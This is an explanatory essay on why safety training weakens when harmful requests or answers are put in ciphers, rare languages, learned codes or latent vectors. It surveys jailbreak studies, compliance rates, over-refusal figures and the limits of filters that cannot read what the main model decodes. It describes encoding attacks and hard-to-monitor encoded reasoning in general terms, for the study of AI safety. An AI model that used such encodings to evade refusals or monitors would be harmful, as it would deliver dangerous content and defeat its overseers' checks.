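# Safety training in natural language and its weakening under unfamiliar encodings

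## What safety training teaches and what an encoding changes

Safety training teaches large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decline harmful requests and behave as their developers intend. It consists mostly of examples in ordinary language, especially English. The models can also work with text in other forms, including rare languages, ciphers and codes that someone teaches them during a conversation. A model that refuses a request in ordinary language will sometimes answer it when it is rewritten in one of these forms, even though its meaning is the same.

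### How a model reads and learns

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts text into tokens before the network receives it. Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains. The algorithm splits a large body of text into bytes, merges the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new token, and repeats the merging until it has a full vocabulary. The tokeniser applies the same merges in the same order to any new text, so the same text always produces the same tokens, although many other splits would spell it equally well ("cat" could also be "c" plus "at"). Vocabularies typically hold 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), which also attributes a famous failure to tokenisation: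 until recently, models miscounted the letter r in "strawberry" because they did not receive the word as separate letters.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token in a very large text collection and adjusts its weights (the learned numbers inside the network) to reduce the error. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a collection of more than 10 trillion tokens, a multilingual mixture "with strong English coverage" that includes web pages, reference works and source code. A collection of that size is bound to contain some cipher puzzles, Morse tables and pages in small languages, so a model can learn skills that nobody set out to teach it.

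Fine-tuning changes a model's weights through further training on a smaller, selected dataset. In in-context learning, the model performs a task from instructions or worked examples in the user's prompt, without changing the weights. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, reports that the original tests of GPT-3 typically used 10 to 100 such examples, and that its developers left open whether the examples taught the model an unfamiliar task or helped it recognise one from pretraining. Similarly, a model that handles a cipher after a few examples may have learned it from those examples or may already have known it.

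### Supervised examples, preferences and rewards

Pretraining alone does not reliably teach a model to answer questions, or to decline some of them. Developers teach both in post-training. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes post-training towards the values in a written constitution, and mentions crowd workers who choose between responses, evaluate safety and test the model adversarially. Post-training recipes differ, but *WildTrace* (2026) names three methods that modern ones usually include.

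Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good responses. For safety, these include harmful requests paired with refusals, mixed in with ordinary tasks and their answers.

Preference training gives the model two responses to the same request and pushes it towards the better one. An older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model to predict human rankings. Direct preference optimisation skips that step and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. To build safety pairs, *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) has the model itself write three answers to each harmful prompt. If these include both a refusal and an unsafe answer, the refusal becomes the preferred response and the unsafe answer the rejected one.

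Reinforcement learning has the model write its own responses and rewards the good ones. At OpenAI, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, score each response for safety, *s*, and for helpfulness, *h*, both between 0 and 1, and set the reward to the product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

A severe violation has *s* = 0 and scores 0, however helpful it is. A perfectly safe reply with *h* = 0.2 scores only 0.2, so the model also cannot score well by giving safe but unhelpful replies.

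Supervised fine-tuning and preference training teach a model different things. In experiments on Hausa, a West African language with comparatively little training text, *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) found that a model fine-tuned only on the best supervised examples wrongly refused 40.5% of harmless requests. Preference training reduced this over-refusal to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful request in the test. The model had learned how to refuse from the supervised examples, and preference training then taught it which requests to refuse.

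Supervised examples can still account for most of what a model learns about refusing harmful requests. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from each stage of training. They measured the share of harmful requests that the model answered instead of refusing. On a benchmark called SORRY-Bench, this rate was 39.0% for the pretrained model, 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 3.9% at the end of the standard assistant recipe. Preference training, which came between the last two measurements, had raised the rate somewhat.

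The simplest refusal is a one-sentence apology ("I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that"). Yuan and colleagues call this a hard refusal and argue that training on it is brittle, because the model learns to judge a prompt's apparent intent, which may be unclear. For GPT-5 they replaced the choice between complying and refusing with three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a "safe completion" that stays at the level of general guidance, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. Anyone who measures refusal by searching for apologies will miscount such replies. In September 2026, OpenAI still assessed GPT-6 Astra on how safely it completes unsafe requests and how well it avoids refusing harmless ones.

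Safety data is a small part of all this training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the Olmo 3 recipe, which has 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets in it, supplies 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs, or about 0.5% and 1.5%. The language of the data can be narrow too. InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained on human feedback before ChatGPT existed, relied on about 40 mostly English-speaking labellers and almost entirely English data, as Türkoğlu notes. Its supervised stage and its reinforcement learning together took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing, against 3,640 for the pretraining of GPT-3. (That ratio predates the long reinforcement learning runs behind current reasoning models, so it is a poor guide to computing budgets in 2026.)

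### What an encoding does to a text

An encoding is a rule-based rewriting of text that changes the surface form and keeps the meaning recoverable. Call the rule *T* and the original text, the plaintext, *x*. An exact encoding has an inverse, *T*⁻¹, that undoes it:

*T*⁻¹(*T*(*x*)) = *x* for every text *x*

For example, *T* could move each letter three places along the alphabet, turning "cat" into "fdw". Moving each letter back three places restores "cat". If the letters are numbered from 0 to 25, the rule is *T*(*n*) = (*n* + 3) mod 26 and its inverse is (*n* − 3) mod 26, where "mod 26" makes the alphabet wrap around, so that x, y and z become a, b and c. *SubTokenTest* (2026), a benchmark of small letter-level tasks, includes a sentence in this cipher that begins "Hgxfdwlrq lv wkh nhb", which decodes to "Education is the key".

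A person who knows the rule can recover the whole message, but the network receives very different input. Current tokenisers can represent any string, including "fdw", because they start from the 256 possible byte values (*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, 2026). But a string gets its own token only if it was frequent in the text used to build the tokeniser. "Cat" is common enough that one token will usually cover it, whereas "fdw" will usually be split into shorter pieces (the exact split depends on the tokeniser). *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) shows the effect on a longer passage. GPT-4o's tokeniser splits 613 characters of English into 128 tokens, and the same passage after a three-letter shift into 294, so the average token shrinks from 4.8 characters to 2.1. To refuse a harmful request in this form, the model has to work from tokens that have little in common with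 those in its plaintext safety examples.

If an encoding has an inverse, the encoded text still contains the original information, but a given model may not be able to recover it. That ability is called comprehension, and it has to be measured separately. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) make this point about their own definition in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, and they add two conditions for a code used as an experimental probe. The code should look like neither ordinary language nor a conventional cipher, so that pretraining is unlikely to have covered it. Its rule should also be simple and fixed, so that a change in the model's behaviour reflects the text's new appearance and not the difficulty of decoding it.

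### From another language to a single vector

The forms that researchers have studied run from near to far, roughly by how much of each a model met in pretraining.

Another major language is the nearest to ordinary English. Translation is not an encoding in the sense above, since no fixed rule converts English to French, and translating a sentence there and back rarely returns the original. It belongs in the range because it keeps most of the meaning while changing most of the tokens. A rare language such as Hausa is further along the range, and a failure to refuse is harder to interpret in that case because the model may also understand less. Anthropic acknowledges that the quality of Claude's output varies by language.

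Look-alike substitution keeps the language but replaces some letters with similar characters, such as "A" with "4" and "E" with "3". People can read the result with little trouble, but the tokeniser splits it into different, shorter tokens. The substitution cannot always be reversed exactly, because a "4" in the original text looks the same as one that replaced an "A".

Well-known ciphers and codes, such as Morse code or the thirteen-letter shift ROT13, replace every letter, but the internet has many explanations and examples of them. In *Jailbroken*, an early analysis of why safety training fails, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) discussed most of the forms described so far and observed that models can often follow instructions in them without their safety behaviour carrying over.

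A learned code is a code that the model did not know from pretraining and learned through fine-tuning or examples in the prompt. Li and colleagues fine-tuned open models and GPT-4.1 mini on text in a substitution code, and taught the code to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet by prompt alone. Learned codes allow the most controlled experiments, since researchers control how much coded text the model is given and can check whether any of it was harmful.

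The most extreme encodings use no characters at all. A model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, before processing it, but a single vector can also represent many tokens. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) kept a model's weights fixed and searched separately for each text to find one input vector from which the model would reproduce it. Llama-3.1-8B could reconstruct up to 1,568 tokens from a single vector, with an accuracy threshold of 99%. Here the model itself performs the decoding step, *T*⁻¹, while encoding requires a search that takes a lot of computation instead of a simple rule. Researchers already study systems that pass such vectors between models. In *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026) found that small models complied with harmful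 requests more often when they exchanged vectors instead of text, even though the links between them had been trained only on harmless data.

### Encoded requests and encoded answers

Studies often speak of "encoded prompts" without separating three situations. Suppose someone asks what a cat eats, and the right answer is "mice".

The request may be encoded while the answer is in plain English. For example, the model receives "Zkdw grhv d fdw hdw?" ("What does a cat eat?") and writes "mice". It has to recognise the content through the code, but it replies in the language in which it learned to refuse, and any person or filter checking the output can read the reply.

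The request may be in plain English and only the answer encoded, so that the model reads an ordinary question and writes "plfh". If the question were harmful, the harm would be fully visible. But the model would have to write its refusal in the encoding, which it has probably never practised, and a checker would need *T*⁻¹ to read what it wrote.

Or both may be encoded, which combines the two difficulties and leaves no plaintext on either side except whatever instructions accompany the code.

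Wei and colleagues found that putting the request in a standard text encoding weakened GPT-4's refusals more than encoding the answer did, and that encoding both weakened them by far the most. This result comes from one 2023 model, so the ordering may not hold elsewhere. Li and colleagues point out that the harmful answers stayed in plaintext in most earlier work, which means that those experiments mainly test whether a model fails to refuse and provide little evidence about how it behaves when it works in the code throughout. Rates from these different setups are not directly comparable.

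### The question in one form

If a request means the same after *T*, does the model's refusal stay the same? In symbols, let *R*(*x*) be 1 if the model refuses request *x* and 0 if it answers. The question is then whether

*R*(*T*(*x*)) = *R*(*x*)

holds, at least on average over many requests. Where the answer comes back in code, the experimenter decodes it with *T*⁻¹ before scoring, so that a refusal in cipher counts as a refusal. The condition covers harmless requests as well as harmful ones. A model that declined everything in code would have a harmful-compliance rate of zero, and yet its refusals would no longer depend on what anyone had asked.

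A model that cannot read the code may produce nonsense or answer a different question. Wei and colleagues labelled such replies "unclear" rather than counting them as refusals. For the same reason, Li and colleagues also check whether utility, the model's score on harmless tasks such as school-level science or arithmetic, stays the same after *T*. If utility and harmful compliance both fall to zero, the model most likely did not understand the text. A model that still solves the arithmetic in code but no longer refuses what it would refuse in English shows a pattern known as mismatched generalisation.

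## Why refusal may reach less far than understanding

Wei and colleagues proposed mismatched generalisation in 2023 to explain why models with extensive safety training still answered some harmful requests. Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training, so a model gains abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. If a harmful request is written in a form that only pretraining covered, the model may understand it well enough to answer, although it has never seen an example of refusing in that form. They could confirm this hypothesis only indirectly, because GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the strongest models they tested, were proprietary.

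### How narrow the safety data are

Large companies publish little of their safety data, but academics and companies have released many safety datasets. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviews 144 of them, published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 113 (78.5%) were in English only, 10 were in Chinese only, five covered one other language each, and 16 combined English with other languages. These counts are indirect evidence about training, because 112 of the datasets were meant only for evaluation and just six consisted of good conversations for a model to learn from. The language of evaluation data still matters, because a developer who tests only in English will not notice failures in other languages.

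*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) also looked at what developers report. Of 24 top-ranked chat models with a technical report, 20 supported a wide range of languages, but only five of the reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers). Some developers may do more than they report. In October 2026 *How I Aligned Your Model* still described the available safety datasets as heavily English-centred. The reason it gave was that developers would like to use a language model to translate harmful prompts, but a well-trained model often refuses.

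These surveys count languages but not ciphers. For encoded text, Wei and colleagues argued from plausibility that large models probably learned standard encodings from the internet, while safety examples probably did not include anything so unnatural. That was a reasonable guess about 2023, but a developer who read their paper could have added encoded examples since.

### Two rules that fit the same examples

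Narrow data would do no harm if the model learned the right rule from them. Let *H*(*x*) be 1 if request *x* is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and let *F*(*x*) be 1 if *x* looks like the text in the safety data and 0 if it does not. Consider a broad rule, "refuse what is harmful", and a narrow rule, "refuse what is harmful and looks familiar":

*R*(broad) = *H*(*x*)

*R*(narrow) = *H*(*x*) × *F*(*x*)

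Every request in the safety data has *F* = 1, so the two rules give the same result on all of them and have the same training error. Testing on held-out requests from the same source does not distinguish them either. The rules differ only on cases like an encoded harmful request, where *H* = 1 and *F* = 0. A model following the broad rule would refuse that request, while one following the narrow rule would answer it.

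D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied this problem in general, before chat assistants existed. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. In image recognition, medical prediction and language processing, they repeated training while changing only an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed. The resulting models performed similarly on ordinary tests but differently on stress tests. They distinguish this from the better-known case in which a misleading feature helps during training, as when a skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. Familiarity is constant across the safety data, so checking for it neither helps nor hurts a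 model during training, unlike relying on the ink marks.

The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that refusal may fail in code. Underspecification predicts that models will vary, and some may have learned the broad rule. D'Amour and colleagues found that pushing a model towards the better rule need not reduce its ordinary performance.

Reinforcement learning does not break the tie in favour of the broad rule. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies, where *wᵢ* is the probability that it follows policy *i* and *rᵢ* is the average reward of that policy on the training tasks. The average reward of the whole mixture is *r̄* = Σ *wᵢrᵢ*. If training adjusts a score *ηᵢ* for each policy, and the weights are the softmax of the scores (each *wᵢ* is proportional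 to e to the power *ηᵢ*), then gradient ascent changes the scores at the rate

d*ηᵢ*/d*t* = *wᵢ*(*rᵢ* − *r̄*)

Policies with less than the best reward eventually die out. Now suppose that policies 1 and 2 tie for the best reward, *r*\*. Subtracting one rate from the other gives

d/d*t* log(*w*₁/*w*₂) = (*w*₁ − *w*₂)(*r*\* − *r̄*)

This is positive if policy 1 started with the larger weight, for as long as some worse policy keeps the average below *r*\*. So if the narrow rule happens to be more likely than the broad one when reinforcement learning begins, training on familiar text will make it even more likely and widen the gap between them.

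Barzdukas and colleagues also built a small demonstration with Gemma 3 1B, an open model from Google. They first fine-tuned it to reply either as "Alice", who answers quiz questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, or as "Bob", who does the reverse. Then they rewarded correct answers to A questions only. Accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, and accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. They planted the two policies by hand, so the experiment shows that such a failure can exist but not how often ordinary safety training produces one.

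### What refusal attaches to

Experiments on ordinary text give some idea of which rule models learn. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) took harmful requests from a safety dataset and removed the harm while keeping the rest of the wording. For example, a request about stealing documents from an office filing cabinet became one about retrieving them legally. A version of Llama 3 with its safeguards removed refused 3.6% of these harmless requests. After fine-tuning on the original harmful requests paired with refusals, along with ordinary tasks, it refused 71.4% of the harmless requests.

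The model had learned to refuse something other than harm. Xue and colleagues also rewrote the harmless requests in steps, and a close paraphrase barely changed the refusal rate (70.6%). The rate fell substantially only when the rewriting dropped specific details (64.3%) and then most of the content (45.4%). I read this as evidence that the model had learned to refuse based on the topic or gist of the training requests more than their exact words. A cipher changes every word but keeps the gist, so this result counts less against the broad rule than it first appears to.

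Other evidence suggests more directly that refusal can depend on a request's form. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) finds that formulaic openings in safety responses make a model more sensitive to superficial cues, even when the openings contain no refusal. Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained against harmful role-play, refused every role-play request that Wei and colleagues tried, including a harmless control, but other forms of request still got through.

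### Why answering carries over when refusing does not

The argument from coverage is incomplete. If narrow data were the whole explanation, models should also fail to follow instructions in code, since the examples that teach instruction-following are mostly natural language too (for InstructGPT, almost entirely English). Yet models can follow instructions in code.

One plausible explanation is that models learn refusal as an exception to a default of answering, so they answer when they do not recognise a request as an exception. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) supports this with evidence from model outputs. It finds that a model's replies to harmful requests resemble one another much more than its replies to ordinary requests do, and that training on a fixed refusal behaves like training on any other fixed sentence that ignores the prompt. A fixed apology teaches the model little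 beyond the fact that the request should be refused, whereas a full answer to an ordinary question gives it something to learn from nearly every word.

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, tested the idea in an artificial language, where they could control what the safety data contained. Each input combined a task symbol with a string of other symbols, and the combination determined whether it was safe (in English, "design" is fine with "bicycle" and not with "bomb"). Some tasks had a second symbol with the same function, which appeared in pretraining but never in safety training, making this a small-scale case of mismatched generalisation. Safety training made small changes to the model's weights that acted mainly on unsafe inputs. When an unsafe input used the second symbol and the model failed to refuse, those changes had hardly any effect,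 and the model processed the input much as it would a safe one. Jain and colleagues analysed only inputs on which refusal had failed, so their analysis does not measure how often refusal fails.

A different explanation would apply even if safety data were as broad as everything else. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that safe behaviour is inherently harder to generalise. Their theory uses the Lipschitz constant of a function *g*, the smallest *L* for which

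|*g*(*a*) − *g*(*b*)| ≤ *L* × |*a* − *b*| for all *a* and *b*

If *L* is large, two similar tasks can require very different behaviour, so an example of one is a poor guide to the other. In a standard control problem, the function from task to best controller can provably have a much larger *L* when the controller must also withstand disturbances. In experiments with a simulated drone and with a language-model agent for customer records, the learner imitated a safe teacher about as easily as an unsafe one on the training tasks. On new tasks, it imitated the safe teacher considerably worse than the unsafe one.

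I would be cautious about applying this result to encodings, because an encoding doesn't change what the right decision is, as a new task may. But the result suggests that training on as much safety data as other data would not guarantee that refusal generalizes as far as understanding.

### Competing objectives

Wei and colleagues named a second failure mode, competing objectives, which does not depend on unfamiliar text at all. Developers train a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. They locate the conflict in the training objective itself. For InstructGPT, it has roughly this form:

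*J* = E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − *β* × KL(*π*, *π*₀) + *γ* × E[log *π*(*z*)]

Here *r* is the reward model's score for answer *y* to request *x*. The KL term measures how far the new model *π* has moved from the earlier model *π*₀, and the last term rewards good prediction of ordinary pretraining text *z*. The constants *β* and *γ* set the weights of these two terms. Only *r* reflects safety, and it also has to cover helpfulness. The model can therefore gain on one term by giving up some safety on another. OpenAI's later reward for GPT-5, helpfulness multiplied by safety, removes this trade-off, but only for prompts that appear in training.

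An encoded request usually combines the two failure modes. Its characters are unfamiliar, and it comes with instructions to decode the text and often to reply in the same encoding. Those instructions are harmless in themselves, and training discourages a model from refusing harmless instructions. A refusal in plain English would also break any instruction to reply in the encoding. If the model answers, the cause could be the unfamiliar characters or the instructions. To tell which, an experimenter needs a control with similar instructions around readable text.

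The same problem affects Wei and colleagues' comparison of encoded requests with encoded answers, and their claim that encoding the request matters more is weak in any case. Among 32 harmful requests, GPT-4 gave three harmful answers when only the request was in code and two when only the answer was, against one in plain English. For Claude v1.3 the order was the other way round, with none and one. The effect of encoding both is much harder to put down to chance, at 11 harmful answers for GPT-4 and 12 for Claude. (Both models date from 2023, so the rates themselves are of historical interest.)

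Wei and colleagues infer from the effect of encoded answers that what a model has already written influences whether it refuses. An answer that is encoded from the start lacks the familiar phrases that usually lead into a refusal.

### What shared meaning would predict

The argument so far rests on the assumption that refusal depends at least partly on how a text looks. If a model instead converts English, French and a cipher into much the same internal representation of meaning, and refusal depends on that representation, then refusal would carry over to every form the model understands, even without safety examples in that form.

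Li and colleagues tested whether safety behaviour and utility rely on the same internal structure. If they do, both should hold up about equally well when the text changes form. In most of the models that the researchers taught a new code, refusal fell much further than utility, which is evidence against their relying on entirely the same structure.

Results from natural languages make it hard to argue that safety training transfers either completely or not at all. *How I Aligned Your Model* reports that translating harmful requests from one benchmark raised Olmo 3.1's harmful-compliance rate from 0% in English to an average of 13.7%. Qwen3.5's rate stayed below 1%, and Llama 3.3 complied more often in English than in translation. Qwen's developers may have used multilingual safety data, so its low rate doesn't prove that English training transferred. Yong and colleagues note that in published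 studies, training against toxic or biased text transfers well between languages but refusal training does not, and they list the reason as an open question. Shared meaning evidently carries over some safety behaviour, but the remaining gap has to be measured for each model and each form of text.

### Scale and safety-capability parity

Wei and colleagues argued that larger models and more data would not cure mismatched generalisation by themselves, and might make it worse. The reasoning is easiest to follow if we split the harmful-compliance rate in two:

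P(harmful answer) = P(understands) × P(answers, given that it understands)

A weak model can answer few harmful requests simply because it cannot read them. When both request and answer were in a standard encoding, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear replies to 91% of the harmful requests. GPT-4 gave no unclear replies and answered about a third of the requests. The larger model had learned to read the encoding but not to refuse reliably in it.

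This is one comparison between two models that differed in more than size. I still think scale alone almost certainly won't fix the problem, because it reliably raises the first factor and isn't guaranteed to lower the second. I am less sure that scale makes the problem worse, because a larger model may also represent meaning in a more unified way, which would help refusal carry over, and its developer may have done more safety training. The risk should be greatest around the time a model first becomes able to use a new form of text.

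Later cipher studies from 2023 supported the idea of mismatched generalisation, although a team at Tencent concluded that ciphers absent from pretraining data would not work. Rivasseau (2026) discusses the Tencent result in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* and reports that alignment weakened, to very different degrees, in frontier models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI when they conversed in a code learned in the prompt.

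New abilities can also create a gap between what a model can do and what it refuses to do, even when requests are not encoded. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) finds that models that refuse a harmful request in chat do not always refuse it when they control a robot. The study used one wording per task and small samples, so it is better evidence that the gap exists than of its size.

Wei and colleagues concluded from their argument about scale that developers need "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. Their clearest example is a filter that runs on a smaller model. Such a filter cannot recognise the harm in a text that only the main model can decode. People who label training data have the same problem when they must judge an answer they cannot read.

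Parity in ability is not enough to ensure refusal, though. A model that decodes a harmful request and then answers it can understand the request but lacks a refusal rule that applies to the decoded content.

Parity is also not strictly necessary, since a simple filter could block everything it cannot read. That might be acceptable for arbitrary ciphers, because few people need to chat in them. But if the filter reads Hausa badly, the same policy would block ordinary questions from Hausa speakers.

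## How well models understand unfamiliar encodings

A refusal gap matters only for encodings that the model can at least partly read. Researchers usually measure comprehension by asking the model to decode harmless text.

### Decoding harmless text

*Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) tested five models on this task with nine methods, grouped by difficulty. The easy ones were the Caesar shift, Atbash (which reverses the alphabet, so a becomes z), Morse code and the Bacon cipher (which turns each letter into a group of five As and Bs). The medium ones were Rail Fence, which rearranges the letters, and Vigenère and Playfair, which replace them according to a keyword. The hard ones were RSA and AES, which are modern encryption methods. For each method, the models had to decode 78 harmless texts, from legal prose to imitation Shakespeare.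 They were given one worked example per method and asked to reason step by step. The table shows the percentage of these texts that each model decoded exactly.

| Model | Caesar | Atbash | Morse | Bacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99 | 90 | 95 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 90 | 17 | 86 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58 | 28 | 56 | 0 |
| Mistral Large | 8 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

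On the medium and hard methods, no model scored above 0.12 on a measure that averages exact matches, overlap of words and phrases, and similarity of characters. That is close to complete failure, which still scores about 0.06 because unrelated texts share some letters by chance. But we can learn little about familiarity from these scores, because Maskey and colleagues framed the task as cryptanalysis, which means decoding without the key, and nobody can read AES that way.

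Scoring only exact matches can understate how much a model has understood. GPT-4o decoded only 17% of the Atbash texts perfectly, but its average character similarity was 0.66, so it often recovered much of the text. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) stopped using exact matching in *Unread or Unenforced?* after it scored genuine decodings as failures. Their new method accepts near matches but also checks for the content words, because a stock opening phrase can make a reply look 90% right even when the subject is missing.

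### What makes an encoding readable

Familiarity from pretraining appears to matter most. Caesar and Atbash are about equally simple, since both replace each letter with one fixed other letter. Yet GPT-4o decoded 90% of the Caesar texts and 17% of the Atbash ones, probably because Caesar shifts are much more common online. Maskey and colleagues went further and concluded that models read only encodings that occur in their pretraining data, although they inferred which encodings those were.

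In *All Code, No Thought*, Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026) studied 28 ciphers and found that models reason better in those that are more common in pretraining data. Some of that correlation could arise because common ciphers also tend to be simple, but simplicity doesn't explain the difference between Caesar and Atbash.

The extra tokens that an encoding produces may matter too. If *N* counts tokens, token inflation is the ratio

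*I* = *N*(*T*(*x*)) / *N*(*x*)

Encoding increased the number of tokens by a factor *I* of about 2.3 for Zychlinski and Kainan's shifted English passage, and Maskey and colleagues report 7.93 for the Bacon cipher. At the higher figure, a common word that normally takes one token becomes about eight fragments with no meaning of their own, and the model has to combine them before it can use anything it learned about the word in training.

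Maskey and colleagues attribute the failure on Bacon to both this inflation and the cipher's rarity, but their experiment cannot separate the two. Inflation alone is a poor predictor of comprehension. Morse also turns each letter into several symbols, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 95% of the Morse texts. *How Surprising Is Historical Italian to Language Models?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about old spelling. Historical Russian took 36% more tokens than its modern equivalent because OpenAI's tokeniser has no tokens for the obsolete letters and falls back on bytes. But texts with similar inflation differed greatly in how well a model could predict them.

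A model also has to reason through each word of an unfamiliar encoding. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "YVMXSNZIP" with the rule *f*(*n*) = 25 − *n*, which is Atbash written as arithmetic. A model that has not memorised the cipher has to convert Y to 24, subtract to get 1, and convert 1 to B. Decoding all nine letters takes 27 such operations and gives "BENCHMARK", which would be one or two tokens in plain English. After enough exposure to a cipher, a model could recognise common words directly and skip most of this work.

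An unfamiliar encoding adds little difficulty if the model decodes a short request once and then reasons in English. If the model has to reason in the encoding, the difficulty recurs with every word, and an early mistake can cause errors in the steps that follow.

### Unreadable, hard to think in, or fluent

An encoding can therefore be unreadable to a given model, readable but hard to reason in, or easy to both read and reason in. Guo and colleagues give the best evidence for the second case. They prompted and fine-tuned up to ten models to reason in each of their ciphers, and measured the models' accuracy on maths problems. Accuracy could drop significantly even when a model could accurately translate the same cipher into English. Frontier models reasoned accurately in ROT13 but struggled in lesser-known ciphers.

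Additional fine-tuning data improved reasoning only slowly, but fine-tuning can work with enough data. Li and colleagues used about 33 million tokens to teach small models one code, and most of those models then kept much of their utility when using it.

Models can also struggle to write in a code. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) reports that prompting without further training could not get four open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3-70B, to reason in legible ROT13. They failed even on "What is the capital of Hawaii?", and even with the letter table in the prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded, and the frontier models that Guo and colleagues tested were fluent in ROT13.

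The regime also depends on whether the model may switch to plain language. In *RASHID* (2026), Bafna, Shim and colleagues enciphered ten real languages to create ones that no model could have been trained on, and asked GPT-5.1 multiple-choice questions in them. The model did best when it translated the question into English before answering, although it had the same information either way. An encoding that is hard to reason in may therefore cause little trouble if only the request is encoded, but a lot if the answer must be encoded too.

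How well a model understands an encoding affects how to interpret its harmful-compliance rate. If the model is fluent in the encoding, confusion probably doesn't explain its answers or refusals, so the rate mostly reflects what it refuses. If the encoding is hard to think in, the model may fail to refuse but write an answer too garbled to count as harmful. If the model can't read the encoding, the rate provides almost no evidence about refusal.

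### When harmful compliance is low because the model cannot read

The earlier split of the harmful-compliance rate into two factors shows the problem. Rearranged, it becomes

P(answers, given that it understands) = P(harmful answer) / P(understands)

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of harmful requests written in an unfamiliar encoding. If it understands every request, it declines nearly all of them, but if it understands only 2%, it answers every one it can read. If it understands none and answers none, the fraction of understood requests that it answers is 0/0, and the test provides no information about refusal.

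(The formula assumes that a harmful answer requires understanding, which is only roughly true: in one of Li and colleagues' noise experiments, harmful answers continued after utility had almost disappeared.)

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that three open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters could not decode ROT13. The smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, could not decode Base64 either, a standard format that writes any data with 64 ordinary characters. They sensibly left these cases out of their results. If they had included them, Llama would probably have scored close to zero for harmfulness in both encodings and looked very safe. But after fine-tuning on an ordinary, harmless dataset, the same model scored 0.30 on harmful requests in plaintext, on a scale from 0 to 1.

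The two larger models, both from the Qwen family, averaged 0.14 and 0.11 in Base64, mostly because of a minority of harmful answers. Without a decoding score, averages this low could mean that the models refused the requests or that they misread them.

Small models often cannot read encoded text. Zhang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to decode text in 19 encodings. Llama recovered nothing in 12 of them, and Mistral recovered nothing in 14. Larger models can also be unable to read a code at first. Before GPT-4.1 mini learned Li and colleagues' code, it scored 0% for harmful compliance and 0% on every utility test in that code.

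Zhang and colleagues studied content guards, separate models that check requests for harm, and explained that the right fix for a failure depends on its cause. If a guard never recovered a message's content, it needs better comprehension, which more training on verdicts won't supply. If it recovered the content and still passed the message, it needs better safety training. When their method could not establish whether a guard had recovered the content, they reported the case as "unmeasured" instead of assuming the guard had failed to read it.

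### When a refusal looks like a failure to read

A benchmark that records only correct answers can also underestimate a model's ability, because it counts refusals as failures. In *Relay-Bench* (2026), a test of long reasoning chains, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped on every encoded problem in one group, with refusal recorded as the reason in the response data.

Maskey and colleagues turned this confusion into a measurement. They compared how well each model decoded harmless texts, harmful instructions and harmful responses. If *P* is the decoding score on each kind of text, their two measures are

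Δ(instruction) = *P*(harmless) − *P*(harmful instructions)

Δ(response) = *P*(harmless) − *P*(harmful responses)

Maskey and colleagues compare a model's exact matches on harmless texts with those on harmful instructions and harmful responses. They regard a drop on harmful instructions as over-refusal, because the user has asked only for the decoded text. The drop on harmful responses measures how far the model avoids generating harmful material, which they consider desirable. Averaged over the four easy methods, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's exact matches fell from 71% on harmless texts to 46% on harmful instructions and 51% on harmful responses. GPT-4o's fell less, from 48% to 42% and 47%.

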